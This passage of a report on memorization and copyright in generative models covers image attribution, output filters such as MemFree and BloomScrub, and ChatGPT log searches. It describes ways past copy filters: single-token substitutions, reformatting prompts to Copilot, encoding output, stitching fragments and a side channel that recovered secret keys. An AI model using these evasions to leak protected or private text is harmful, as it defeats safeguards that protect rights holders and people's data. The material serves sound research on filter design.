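4. To remove a training picture, switch off every small model that used it and generate again from the same noise.

No two training pictures have the same combination of models, so every other picture still has at least one active model that trained on it. In principle, 20 models are enough for 184,756 training pictures, because there are that many ways to choose 10 models out of 20.

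Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. The more training data a generator had, the less its output changed when they removed the most influential item, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. One generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged. A resemblance to one training picture is therefore weak evidence that the output came from it, unless the match is very close.

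Few outputs were completely unattributable. In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever training picture the researchers removed. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable therefore depends on treating small changes as no change. Averaging several models might also weaken the influence of individual pictures, so the researchers retrained 1,282 ordinary models. They found the same trend, but only with training sets of at most 1,024 pictures of digits.

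The larger problem is that a picture can be unattributable and still be a copy. Suppose a photograph appears 100 times in the training data and the model reproduces it. Removing any one copy would probably change nothing, so this test couldn't attribute the output to any of them. Stable Diffusion was most likely to reproduce heavily duplicated pictures. Dai and Gifford recognize that repeated information may prevent attribution, and suggest that deduplication could make it easier.

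They also acknowledge that large models can produce nearly identical copies, at a rate of "around one in a million". That figure appears to come from dividing about 100 extracted pictures by the 175 million generated in the 2023 study. But that study flagged a caption only if at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated from it were nearly identical. Anyone using a flagged caption would have had at least a 2% chance of getting a copy on each attempt.

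Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could help a developer argue in court that a model had no access to a work. They also propose guaranteeing unattributable output by generating pictures until one barely changes when any single training item is removed. Neither idea works for duplicated pictures unless the developer first groups all the copies of a work together. The law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects attribution to fail for the models that matter, which would leave courts to find other ways to tell copying from coincidence.

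## Tests of filters that block copied output

A developer can keep a memorized passage from reaching users by comparing each of the model's outputs with stored training items and blocking matches. This filter has to be fast because it may check every few words of an answer against billions of stored sequences.

### How a Bloom filter works

Many designs use a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences belong to a collection. It doesn't store the sequences themselves. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which turns a sequence into a random-looking position in the row. A developer uses it as follows:

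1. Take each sequence that the filter should block, such as every run of ten tokens in a set of books.
2. Compute the sequence's k positions and set the bits there to 1.
3. When the model writes an answer, compute the positions for each run of ten tokens in the answer.
4. If all k bits are 1, report a match. If any of them is 0, the run is not in the collection.

A Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence, because storing it set all of its bits to 1. But it sometimes flags a sequence that was never stored, because other sequences have set the same bits. At the most efficient size, about half of the bits are 1, so the chance of a false alarm with k hash functions is about (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 128 for seven functions and about one in a million for twenty.

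Fewer false alarms require more memory. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, give the number of bits for N sequences and a false alarm rate f:

bits = −N × ln f / (ln 2)²

For ten billion sequences, and answers that take 500 lookups each, this gives:

| False alarms per lookup | Memory | Answers with at least one false alarm |
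|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 GB | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 GB | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 36 GB | 0.05% |

A filter that discards the whole answer after any match would discard almost every answer if its false-alarm rate were 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in a million, it would work well but need three times as much memory. A filter that replaces only the word that completed the match can tolerate more false alarms. Speed is hardly a problem in either case. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

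### Copilot's and OpenAI's filters

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, has had an optional filter since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub (2023) announced an updated version that compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public code on GitHub.com. Programmers can block matches or see them along with the repositories they appear in. Showing matches makes sense for open-source code, which a programmer may often reuse by following its license.

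According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter's index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. The feature that shows sources doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered, and some Copilot products don't support blocking. Still, GitHub has a financial reason to make the filter work, because it promises to cover certain legal claims against customers who use it. It later extended the promise, with conditions, to customers who choose to see matches.

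GitHub says that less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. The share that is copied could be lower, because two programmers can write the same routine code independently, or higher, because an altered copy may not match.

OpenAI's filter covers much less of its training data. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief from the authors' lawsuit, describes a Bloom filter that screens text as the model generates it. OpenAI considered it infeasible to check every output against hundreds of billions or trillions of words, so it ran internal tests to find sequences that were more prone to regurgitation and stored only those. Ten trillion tokens contain up to ten trillion runs of ten tokens, and a Bloom filter holding them all with a false alarm rate of one in a million would take about 36 terabytes, far more than a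 server normally holds in memory.

Storing only the passages that tests extracted is a sensible use of memory, since models never reproduce most of their training text. But OpenAI's filter will probably miss any passage that its tests missed, and the results of extraction tests depend heavily on the prompt. Researchers extracted far more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, for example, when they used longer prompts. OpenAI's description omits how the company ran its tests and how many sequences the filter holds. Logs from before the filter existed would help to show how much it blocks.

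### Near copies that pass an exact filter

Since the details of Copilot's filter were secret, Ippolito and colleagues built their own, called MemFree, for GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Each time the model chooses a token, MemFree checks whether the run of ten tokens ending with it is in the filter. If it is, the model has to choose a different token. To save memory, the researchers stored only runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which took up 1.6 GB, compared with 40.5 GB for all runs.

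A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters completed more than 12,000 training passages exactly without the filter, and four with it. The filter did not include those four because they were too rare in the Pile.

Many outputs were still close copies. The model could pass the filter by changing one token in each run of ten, for example by writing "&" for "and", and then continuing with the original text. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass. The researchers measured similarity to the original with BLEU, a score based on shared words and short phrases that gives identical texts a 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as a copy. With the filter on, the average score was still around 0.6 for models of every size.

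They also found that prompting Copilot to change the format of its code got memorized code past its filter. Sometimes Copilot slightly changed the spelling or spacing without being prompted to, and this was enough for the code to pass.

A filter that blocks only exact matches would miss many copies even if it didn't alter the text. In one set of tests of unfiltered models, up to half of the copies counted differed slightly from the original. Long copies are especially likely to contain differences, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they recovered books from chatbots.

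### Rewriting copied passages

A filter can also have a model rewrite the copied parts of an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, propose a method called BloomScrub:

1. Store every run of 25 characters from the protected works in a Bloom filter, ignoring spacing, punctuation and capitals.
2. Look up every run of 25 characters in the model's answer, and join overlapping matches into longer quotations.
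3. If any quotation exceeds a chosen limit, such as 50 characters, give a second model the answer and a list of its quotations, and ask for a new version without them.
4. Check the new version and repeat if necessary.
5. If a quotation is still too long after a set number of attempts, refuse to answer.

Since a Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence, the method guarantees that no answer contains a quotation from the protected works longer than the set limit. False alarms also matter less than in a filter that acts on a single match, because all 26 overlapping runs in a 50-character passage would have to match by chance.

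Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning it on news articles. They gave the model the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its continuation with the original. They also tested how well it answered questions about the facts in the articles.

| Method | Longest match, *New York Times* articles | Longest match, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | Score on factual questions (*Times*) |
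|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub without refusals | 54 characters | 50 characters | 47.8% |

About 20% of the unfiltered answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. Rewriting reduced this to 0.1% or less. But 10.9% of the rewritten answers about *Times* articles still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, so enforcing that limit would require refusing about one request in nine. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, since these prompts came from articles the model had just trained on.

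Some of the remaining quotations were names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long and which an answer about the church can hardly avoid. The rewriting model often kept such names, but MemFree would have forced it to change them.

The guarantee covers only exact wording. A copy with one altered letter in every 40 would satisfy a limit of 50 characters. In practice, BloomScrub's answers differed from the originals much more than MemFree's did, because BloomScrub's second model rewrote whole passages instead of replacing single tokens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases and other loose copying remain an open problem.

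### Alternatives to a list of protected works

The method in *Anchored Decoding*, which keeps a capable model close to a "safe" one, needs no list of protected works. At each step, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, with weights that add up to 1:

combined probability ∝ (safe model's probability)ʷ × (capable model's probability)¹⁻ʷ

A larger w keeps the output closer to the safe model. The program uses the smallest w that stays within a budget for how far the output may depart from the safe model, and carries any unused budget over to later tokens. If the two models' predictions for words in the prompt differ greatly, which suggests that the capable model has memorized them, the program starts with a smaller budget.

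In tests with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, adding a safe model to a capable one closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two. Running Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters took about 1.1 times as much computation as running Llama alone.

The main version of the formal guarantee limits only how far the combined model departs from the safe model on average over all possible outputs, so it can still allow a particular passage to be copied often. Suppose the safe model would produce a certain 50-token passage with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰. A limit of 100 bits could still allow the combined model to produce it up to 63% of the time. To guarantee that the chance of copying is negligible, a developer would need the stricter variant, which limits the departure for every output separately.

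*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three other defenses. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it had memorized much of five out-of-copyright novels. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced 26% of the following text on average.

The first defense subtracts the predictions of a smaller model that has also trained on the novels, which makes their wording less likely. Copying fell only to between 19% and 20%. The second trains the model to prefer refusals over copies. This reduced copying to 0.2%, but 58% of the model's answers to factual questions then fell into repetitive loops. (The problem was much less severe in another model, Mistral 7B, at 10% to 14%.)

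The third defense checks the model's internal activity before the model writes anything, and refuses the request if that activity suggests the model is about to draw on one of the novels. It reduced copying to 2.9%, but it also refused 84% of requests to describe events in the novels, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. The benchmark counts close retellings of such scenes as copying, but a reader could want a description for an essay. Alshehyari and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to suppress loose copying selectively.

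### Similarity search for pictures

An image filter can compare embeddings, as developers do when they remove duplicate pictures. It searches an index for the pictures most similar to each output and blocks the output if the SSCD score or a similar measure exceeds a threshold. A Bloom filter doesn't work for pictures because even slight cropping changes a picture's hash completely.

A low similarity threshold blocks new pictures that happen to resemble old ones, while a high threshold lets altered copies through. CopyShield shows how a developer might choose a threshold for text. Alshehyari and colleagues compared passages from the protected novels with passages from unrelated books and found an average similarity of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.095. They set the threshold at 0.625, about three standard deviations above the average, so that only about one unrelated pair in a thousand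 should exceed it.

A threshold that wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs is strict enough for comparing an output with one stored item, but not for searching a large index. If the comparisons were independent, an output unrelated to all 1,000 items in an index would still match at least one of them 63% of the time. An index of millions of pictures needs a far stricter threshold, which would let more altered copies through.

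Deduplicating the index could also make the filter miss copies. At a threshold of 0.75, two edited versions of a photograph can each count as a copy of the original but have a similarity of only 0.56 to each other. If deduplication left only one edited version in the index, the filter could miss a copy of the other.

### What filters cost

An automatic filter can't easily distinguish a lawful quotation from an infringing one. Ippolito and colleagues checked how much of the reference text in standard benchmarks MemFree would block. Among summaries of bills in the US Congress, 89% contained at least one run of ten tokens that MemFree would block. It would block only 3% of all runs, and about a third of those would be false alarms, given the filter's false-alarm rate of 1%. The rest included the names of laws. In one set of Russian texts, MemFree would block 43% of runs. GPT-Neo's vocabulary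 suits English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so a run of ten may cover only a few words.

A filter that blocked only longer runs of matching text would cause fewer of these problems but allow longer copies. A developer could also leave laws, Wikipedia and other freely usable text out of the filter.

The developer must maintain an index of the works it wants to protect. Copilot needs a detailed index to show programmers where the code came from. A Bloom filter contains no readable text, so a service can run one without keeping a copy of the works. Adding a work is easy, but removing one means rebuilding the filter, because other works may share its bits.

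Filters can also reveal which sequences are in their index. If a filter blocks every sequence in its index, any sequence the system outputs is not there, and one that it would normally complete but doesn't probably is. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this to study Copilot in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They took code from successive versions of a popular program and checked which parts Copilot would produce with its filter on. It produced all the code written after October 2021, which suggested that its training data ended then. GitHub's newer index should reveal less about training, since it covers public code whether or not the model trained on it.

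A filter meant to protect passwords or medical records could expose them. In another experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter for GPT-Neo. The model had never trained on the keys, yet the researchers recovered about 90% of them by querying the filtered system. Each key took more than 300,000 queries on average, so a limit on queries would make the attack harder.

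A filter can also undermine differential privacy, because the guarantee doesn't cover answers that depend on consulting the training data again. Debenedetti and colleagues show that even deduplication before private training can invalidate the guarantee. One person's record can determine whether deduplication removes many others as near-duplicates, so adding or removing that record may change the training data by much more than one record.

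### Theoretical limits

Two sets of theorems show that some filters can't work in general. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish between filters that look for patterns, such as certain words, and filters that judge meaning. Their main theorem, about the second kind, assumes that the model can put its output into any reversible code a user specifies, that the filter doesn't know the code, and that the filter must block anything the user could decode into forbidden text.

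For any output that the filter permits and any that it forbids, some encoding turns the forbidden output into the permitted one. The permitted output could therefore be an encoded copy of the forbidden one, so a filter that satisfies these assumptions must block everything or nothing.

The theorem doesn't apply to a search for exact copies, because the filter only has to find certain runs of characters. Glukhov and colleagues point out that such a filter would still miss encoded text, and that a user could assemble a forbidden text from several permitted answers. For example, a limit of 50 characters per quotation doesn't stop a user from collecting many short quotations. In 2023, models often made mistakes when encoding text, but the researchers expected tools for running code to reduce these mistakes.

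These limits matter mainly when someone deliberately tries to extract a text. A filter can still stop accidental copying, because a user who isn't looking for a copy has no reason to ask for one in code. Someone who wants to read a novel would also usually find it easier to buy the book than to assemble it from fragments.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on filters for both prompts and outputs. They assume that time-lock puzzles (cryptographic puzzles that take a certain amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut) exist. If a prompt hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, they show that one can construct a model that solves the puzzle and follows the request, while no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They also show that for any model there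 is a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

Both theorems show that such models could exist, but not that current chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Exact copying is easy to recognize if the developer has a list of the protected texts, so the theorem about outputs doesn't prevent developers from blocking it. The theorem about prompts is more relevant to systems that try to block requests for copyrighted text before the model answers. But it covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out a detector like CopyShield's.

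Loose retellings are harder to filter, since even courts can disagree about whether one infringes copyright. But the theorem about outputs uses an artificial standard of harm, built for the proof, so it doesn't show that a good filter for retellings is impossible.

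## What ordinary use of deployed systems shows

How often a chatbot gives users passages from its training data depends on the model, its safeguards and what people ask for. Most users want a letter, an explanation or some working code rather than such a passage. Extraction tests can't measure how often copying happens in ordinary use, because testers choose requests that are likely to produce copies. Researchers have instead compared answers to everyday requests with text on the web, and litigants have searched millions of stored conversations.

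### Everyday requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary writing tasks to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used 3,696 prompts, such as "Write a travel blog post about Rwanda", and made no attempt to elicit copies. Since the companies don't disclose their training data, the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted every run of at least 50 characters that also appeared in that text, excluding anything the model could have taken from the prompt.

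These runs made up 7% to 15% of the average answer, with Google's Gemini models at the low end and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at the high end. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models, taken from two public collections.

Fifty characters is only about nine words, however, so not every match is a sign of memorization. GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. But Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone could come up with. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words.

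To see how much overlap is normal, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories and explanations that people had posted on Reddit. At least half of these contained no match of 50 characters. The models' answers to the same prompts overlapped more with the web, with medians as high as 7.5%. Human-written film reviews were an exception, averaging above 7% overlap because of plagiarism. Of 135 human reviews that matched the web almost entirely, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

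Some of the gap between models and people may come from style, since chatbots write more conventionally than most Reddit users. In another comparison that avoids this problem, the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization accounts for a good part of the overlap.

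The models' explanatory writing overlapped with web text three to ten times as much as their creative writing did. Requests for encyclopedia articles produced the highest average overlap, at over 27%. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. The models also repeated quotations from news stories, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one.

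Aerni and colleagues then instructed the models not to reproduce existing text. The average overlap fell from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models, but the models still occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters in a row. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add and is probably worth including, but it can't replace a filter for long copies.

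### Code suggestions

Models seem to copy code more readily than prose. Six of the nine longest matches in the study contained code, although none of the prompts explicitly asked for a program. In a tutorial on setting up a web server, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters. Much of the matching code was boilerplate that programmers write the same way, but some included variable names and comments unlikely to match by chance.

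At GitHub's estimated match rate of less than 1% for Copilot, a programmer who receives 200 suggestions a day could get a match or two every day. Albert Ziegler's earlier study of Copilot, published on GitHub's blog in 2021, suggested that copying was rare in normal use. Both results come from GitHub, which sells Copilot, and neither covers the long programs that coding agents now write.

### Searches of chat logs

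The lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft have produced much larger records. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and experts searched them for the plaintiffs' works. Microsoft (2026) reports a similar search of conversations with its Copilot chatbot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot. The table shows the main results, as OpenAI and Microsoft reported them in court filings on September 4, 2026.

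| Who searched | Conversations | Works searched for | Copies found | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million, ChatGPT | News articles | 24 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million, ChatGPT | 212 books | 14 | 0.7 |
| Authors' expert | 108 million, ChatGPT | Books | 31 | 0.3 |
| Authors' expert | 8.2 million, Microsoft Copilot | Books | 24 | 2.9 |

The publishers' experts did their own searches. According to OpenAI, they found 1.1 copies per million for the *New York Times* and the Daily News papers, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for *The Intercept*. (One copy in 20 million conversations would be 0.05 per million, so the last figure must come from a larger set of logs or a different unit.)

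Most of the copies were short. OpenAI says that 12 of the 14 book copies were 32 words or fewer, and that the other two were 67 and 122 words. It also says that no copy exceeded 0.017% of its book, but a 122-word copy would be that small a share only if the book had more than 700,000 words. That is over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The longest news copies it mentions were 29 and 43 words.

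The plaintiffs' experts had a strong incentive to find copies, but according to the defendants, they found about as few as OpenAI's expert did. This is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gave its users long, exact copies of these particular works.

The logs are weaker evidence of why copying is rare than of how often it happens, because they show the combined result of deduplication, training, refusals, the output filter and the fact that few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel. OpenAI cites the low counts as proof that its measures against copying are highly effective, but nobody can tell how much any one measure contributed without logs from a version of ChatGPT that lacked it.

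### What the rates count

The searches looked only for the plaintiffs' works, so a conversation in which ChatGPT wrote out a song, or an article from another newspaper, would count as free of copying. Aerni and colleagues compared answers with a large part of the web and found matches of at least 1,000 characters in about 100 of every million answers. This is about 80 times the rate at which OpenAI's expert found copies of news articles, even though most of those copies were far shorter. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Aerni and colleagues chose their own prompts and also counted Wikipedia and standard code. But copying from all sources is clearly much more common than copying from a few plaintiffs.

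Even among the plaintiffs' books, copying was concentrated in a few. Microsoft says the plaintiffs' expert found copies in the logs from only ten of the 212 books. The extraction tests showed a similar concentration.

The minimum length of a match also strongly affects the count. In the Microsoft Copilot search, the expert counted responses with 30 matching words, or about 170 characters. In Aerni and colleagues' results, the number of matches falls steeply as the minimum rises, so a search for 15-word matches would probably have found many more, including more stock phrases. Because most of the book copies from ChatGPT were no longer than 32 words, a 35-word minimum would have removed nearly all of them.

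Searches for matching words also miss close paraphrases. The publishers complain that ChatGPT "closely summariz[es]" their articles, which wouldn't show up in these counts.

OpenAI also removed personal details from the logs before handing them over. In a July motion, the publishers say that the remaining redactions cover names and the publishers' own web addresses and have hampered their searches (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A news story rarely goes 30 words without naming someone. If a redaction replaced a name in the middle of a copied passage, a search for an unbroken run of words could miss the passage. The counts may therefore be too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

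The rate of copying also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per output. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, so the 14 book copies come to 0.7 per million conversations but only 0.15 per million outputs. Both totals include requests for help with things like spreadsheets and recipes, which were unlikely to produce a copy of a novel. A publisher might care more about how often people get a copy when they ask about one of its articles. None of these figures measures that rate, which could be much higher.

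Finally, a tiny rate can still produce many copies. At 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies of the publishers' articles. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, there would be about 62,000 such copies a year, most of them a few dozen words long. This would hardly replace a newspaper subscription, but a leak of private medical records at the same rate would be a serious problem. (How much higher the true rate could be, given so few copies, is a statistical question for the next section.)

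### Tests that tried to force copies

Experts on both sides also prompted the models directly. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. He then tried much harder with 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text using more than 9,400 prompts. That average could mean a sentence from every article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the others.

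Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers say 10.8 million articles were taken. If the tests covered all of them, 2.6% would be about 280,000 articles.

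For books, the authors' expert made about 5.3 million attempts, mostly by giving the models passages from a book and telling them to continue word for word. Microsoft says fewer than 1% of these attempts produced a 30-word match, which could still be as many as 53,000 attempts. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. Using a different procedure, Ahmed and colleagues had recovered none of that book from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

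OpenAI objects that the publishers' experts used models and settings that weren't available in the consumer version of ChatGPT. This objection is fair if the question is what ordinary users receive, but testing without the usual safeguards is a better way to find out what a model has memorized. The logs support the claim that regurgitation of these works was rare, but not Microsoft's stronger claim that memorization is "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality". A model that can continue a novel for 1,899 words has memorized part of it, even if users rarely prompt it to do so.

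### The dispute over missing logs

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. They had asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted fewer after OpenAI cited the cost of processing them. OpenAI then refused to hand over the full 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever ordered. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

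News Plaintiffs say that the first version of the sample, which OpenAI delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say it compressed tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and deleted billions more that users had erased or marked as temporary. They say it also deleted nearly all records from its API, the service other companies use to build products on its models. They allege that the deletions continued after May 2025, when Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all such logs. In February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

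Some of the deleted conversations belonged to the sample. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, partly because of deletions and partly because of a processing error. (The numbers they give for each cause add up to nearer 9%.)

Replacing a tenth of the sample would matter little if the lost conversations were like the others. Their loss would hide nine-tenths of all the copying only if they contained copies about 80 times as often as the rest, which seems unlikely for accidental copying. The publishers complain more specifically that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. This could seriously distort a count of text copied from live news sites, but it matters less for measuring what the models memorized.

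Deletions outside the sample are harder to assess. People who delete a conversation, or mark it as temporary, may use ChatGPT for different reasons than people who don't. If the API records are gone, nobody can check how often products built on OpenAI's models copied text for their users.

### The older logs

In April 2026, OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco testified that the company had also compiled sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations, with personal details already removed. The News Plaintiffs say that the larger set existed by June 2023, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They also say that OpenAI told the court it would have to build a system to search such logs for their articles, although it already had tools to do this and had used them.

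OpenAI had argued that these collections were incomplete and unrepresentative, and that they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million. It later said the publishers had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025. The court ordered OpenAI to produce it.

Many of the conversations in the older logs apparently took place before OpenAI's output filter was in use, so if the filter prevented much copying, these logs should contain more copies than the later ones. The authors' expert seems to have searched the older logs, since 20, 78 and 10 million add up to the 108 million conversations in his count. OpenAI describes his sample as larger than its own and overlapping with it.

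He found 31 copies of the authors' books in all. If these include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million, the other 88 million conversations contained only 17. That would be about 0.2 per million, compared with 0.7 in the sample, the opposite of what an effective filter should produce. But the comparison is too rough to show that the filter does nothing. The numbers are small, the two experts may have counted differently, and the models and how people used them changed between 2023 and 2024. It would be much more informative if one expert searched both sets by the same rules and reported separate totals.

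### What the court has yet to decide

As a penalty for the missing evidence, the publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. That finding would settle the point for the lawsuit but, as a sanction, wouldn't show how often ChatGPT copied anything.

Class Plaintiffs, who are authors, filed their own motion a day after OpenAI filed its motion. In the public version, they blacked out their evidence that the models reproduce their books for users, so outsiders can't yet compare it with OpenAI's figures.

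On October 23, 2026, the publishers replied to OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing mainly that the companies had no right to copy articles for training or to fetch them for chatbot answers. The court had not yet ruled on the companies' motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A ruling on those arguments might not resolve the dispute over how often ChatGPT copies articles.

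## How reliably the absence of copying can be measured

A test for copying can raise a false alarm when a model completes a training passage only because the passage is easy to predict, or it can miss a passage that the model has memorized. Researchers can now measure false alarms fairly well. Missed copies are much harder to measure, and they matter more to a developer who wants to show that a model doesn't copy.

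### False alarms and the matched comparison

Some tests of memorization can count text as memorized even if the model was never trained on it. One method, from 2024, searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, and found a 14-token prompt after which Llama 2 13B gave high probability to a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that it did.

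Cooper and colleagues' remedy is a matched comparison, which runs the same test on comparable text that the model never saw:

1. Choose the passages to test, and N similar passages that were not in the training data.
2. Prompt the model in the same way for every passage, and compute the probability that it produces the correct continuation. This is the passage's score.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms before looking at the scores.
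4. Rank each tested passage against the unseen ones, and conclude that the model memorized it only if p, defined below, is no higher than the chosen rate.

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the model never saw the tested passage, that passage is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a ranking with N other unseen passages. With 5,000 of these and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the test flags the passage only if it outscores at least 4,996 of them. An unseen passage would be flagged by chance 5 times in 5,001.

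Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which the model had trained on, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

With greedy decoding, a passage scores 1 if the model completes it exactly and 0 otherwise. When the suffix was 10 tokens long, OLMo 2 completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed 91 of the unseen ones, so p can't fall below 92/5,001, or 1.84%, and about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the lowest possible p was 0.04%. That limit was set by the one "unseen" passage it completed, which turned out to contain older text. With one-token suffixes, the model completed 65% of the training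 passages and 58% of the unseen ones.

Testers can choose the false-alarm rate if they use exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counted as memorized only if the model gave it a probability above 95%, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 9 in a million. After subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 2.64% of passages with the 50-token suffix and 1.06% with the 10-token suffix, even though the model completed far fewer of the longer suffixes exactly.

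### What the comparison depends on

The guarantee holds only if the unseen passages are truly unseen and comparable. Mistakenly including older text makes the test too cautious. Twelve of the 5,000 passages from 2024 contained such text, and some scored so high that they raised the threshold and hid real memorization. Removing all twelve increased the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

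A poor match can also cause too many false alarms, because the threshold will be too low if the unseen passages are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 may cover people and events absent from OLMo 2's training data, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from general knowledge rather than memorized wording. Sometimes no good match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other authors' mysteries and say so.

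The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, averaged over the possible choices of unseen passages. For any particular set of 5,000 unseen passages, one can be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.18%, rather than 0.1%. False alarms also add up when someone tests many passages. At a rate of 0.1%, testing 5,000 passages that the model never saw would produce about five. Keeping the chance of even one to 0.1% would take about five million unseen passages for comparison. An author who searches a thousand passages and presents the best match therefore has weaker evidence than one who tests a single striking passage.

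### Memorized text that is practically impossible to extract

The rank test doesn't suit a single book, because the tester scores thousands of overlapping passages that aren't independent. Cooper and colleagues used a simpler rule for books. They paired each book in Llama 3.1's training data with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. The highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, became the threshold for the older one.

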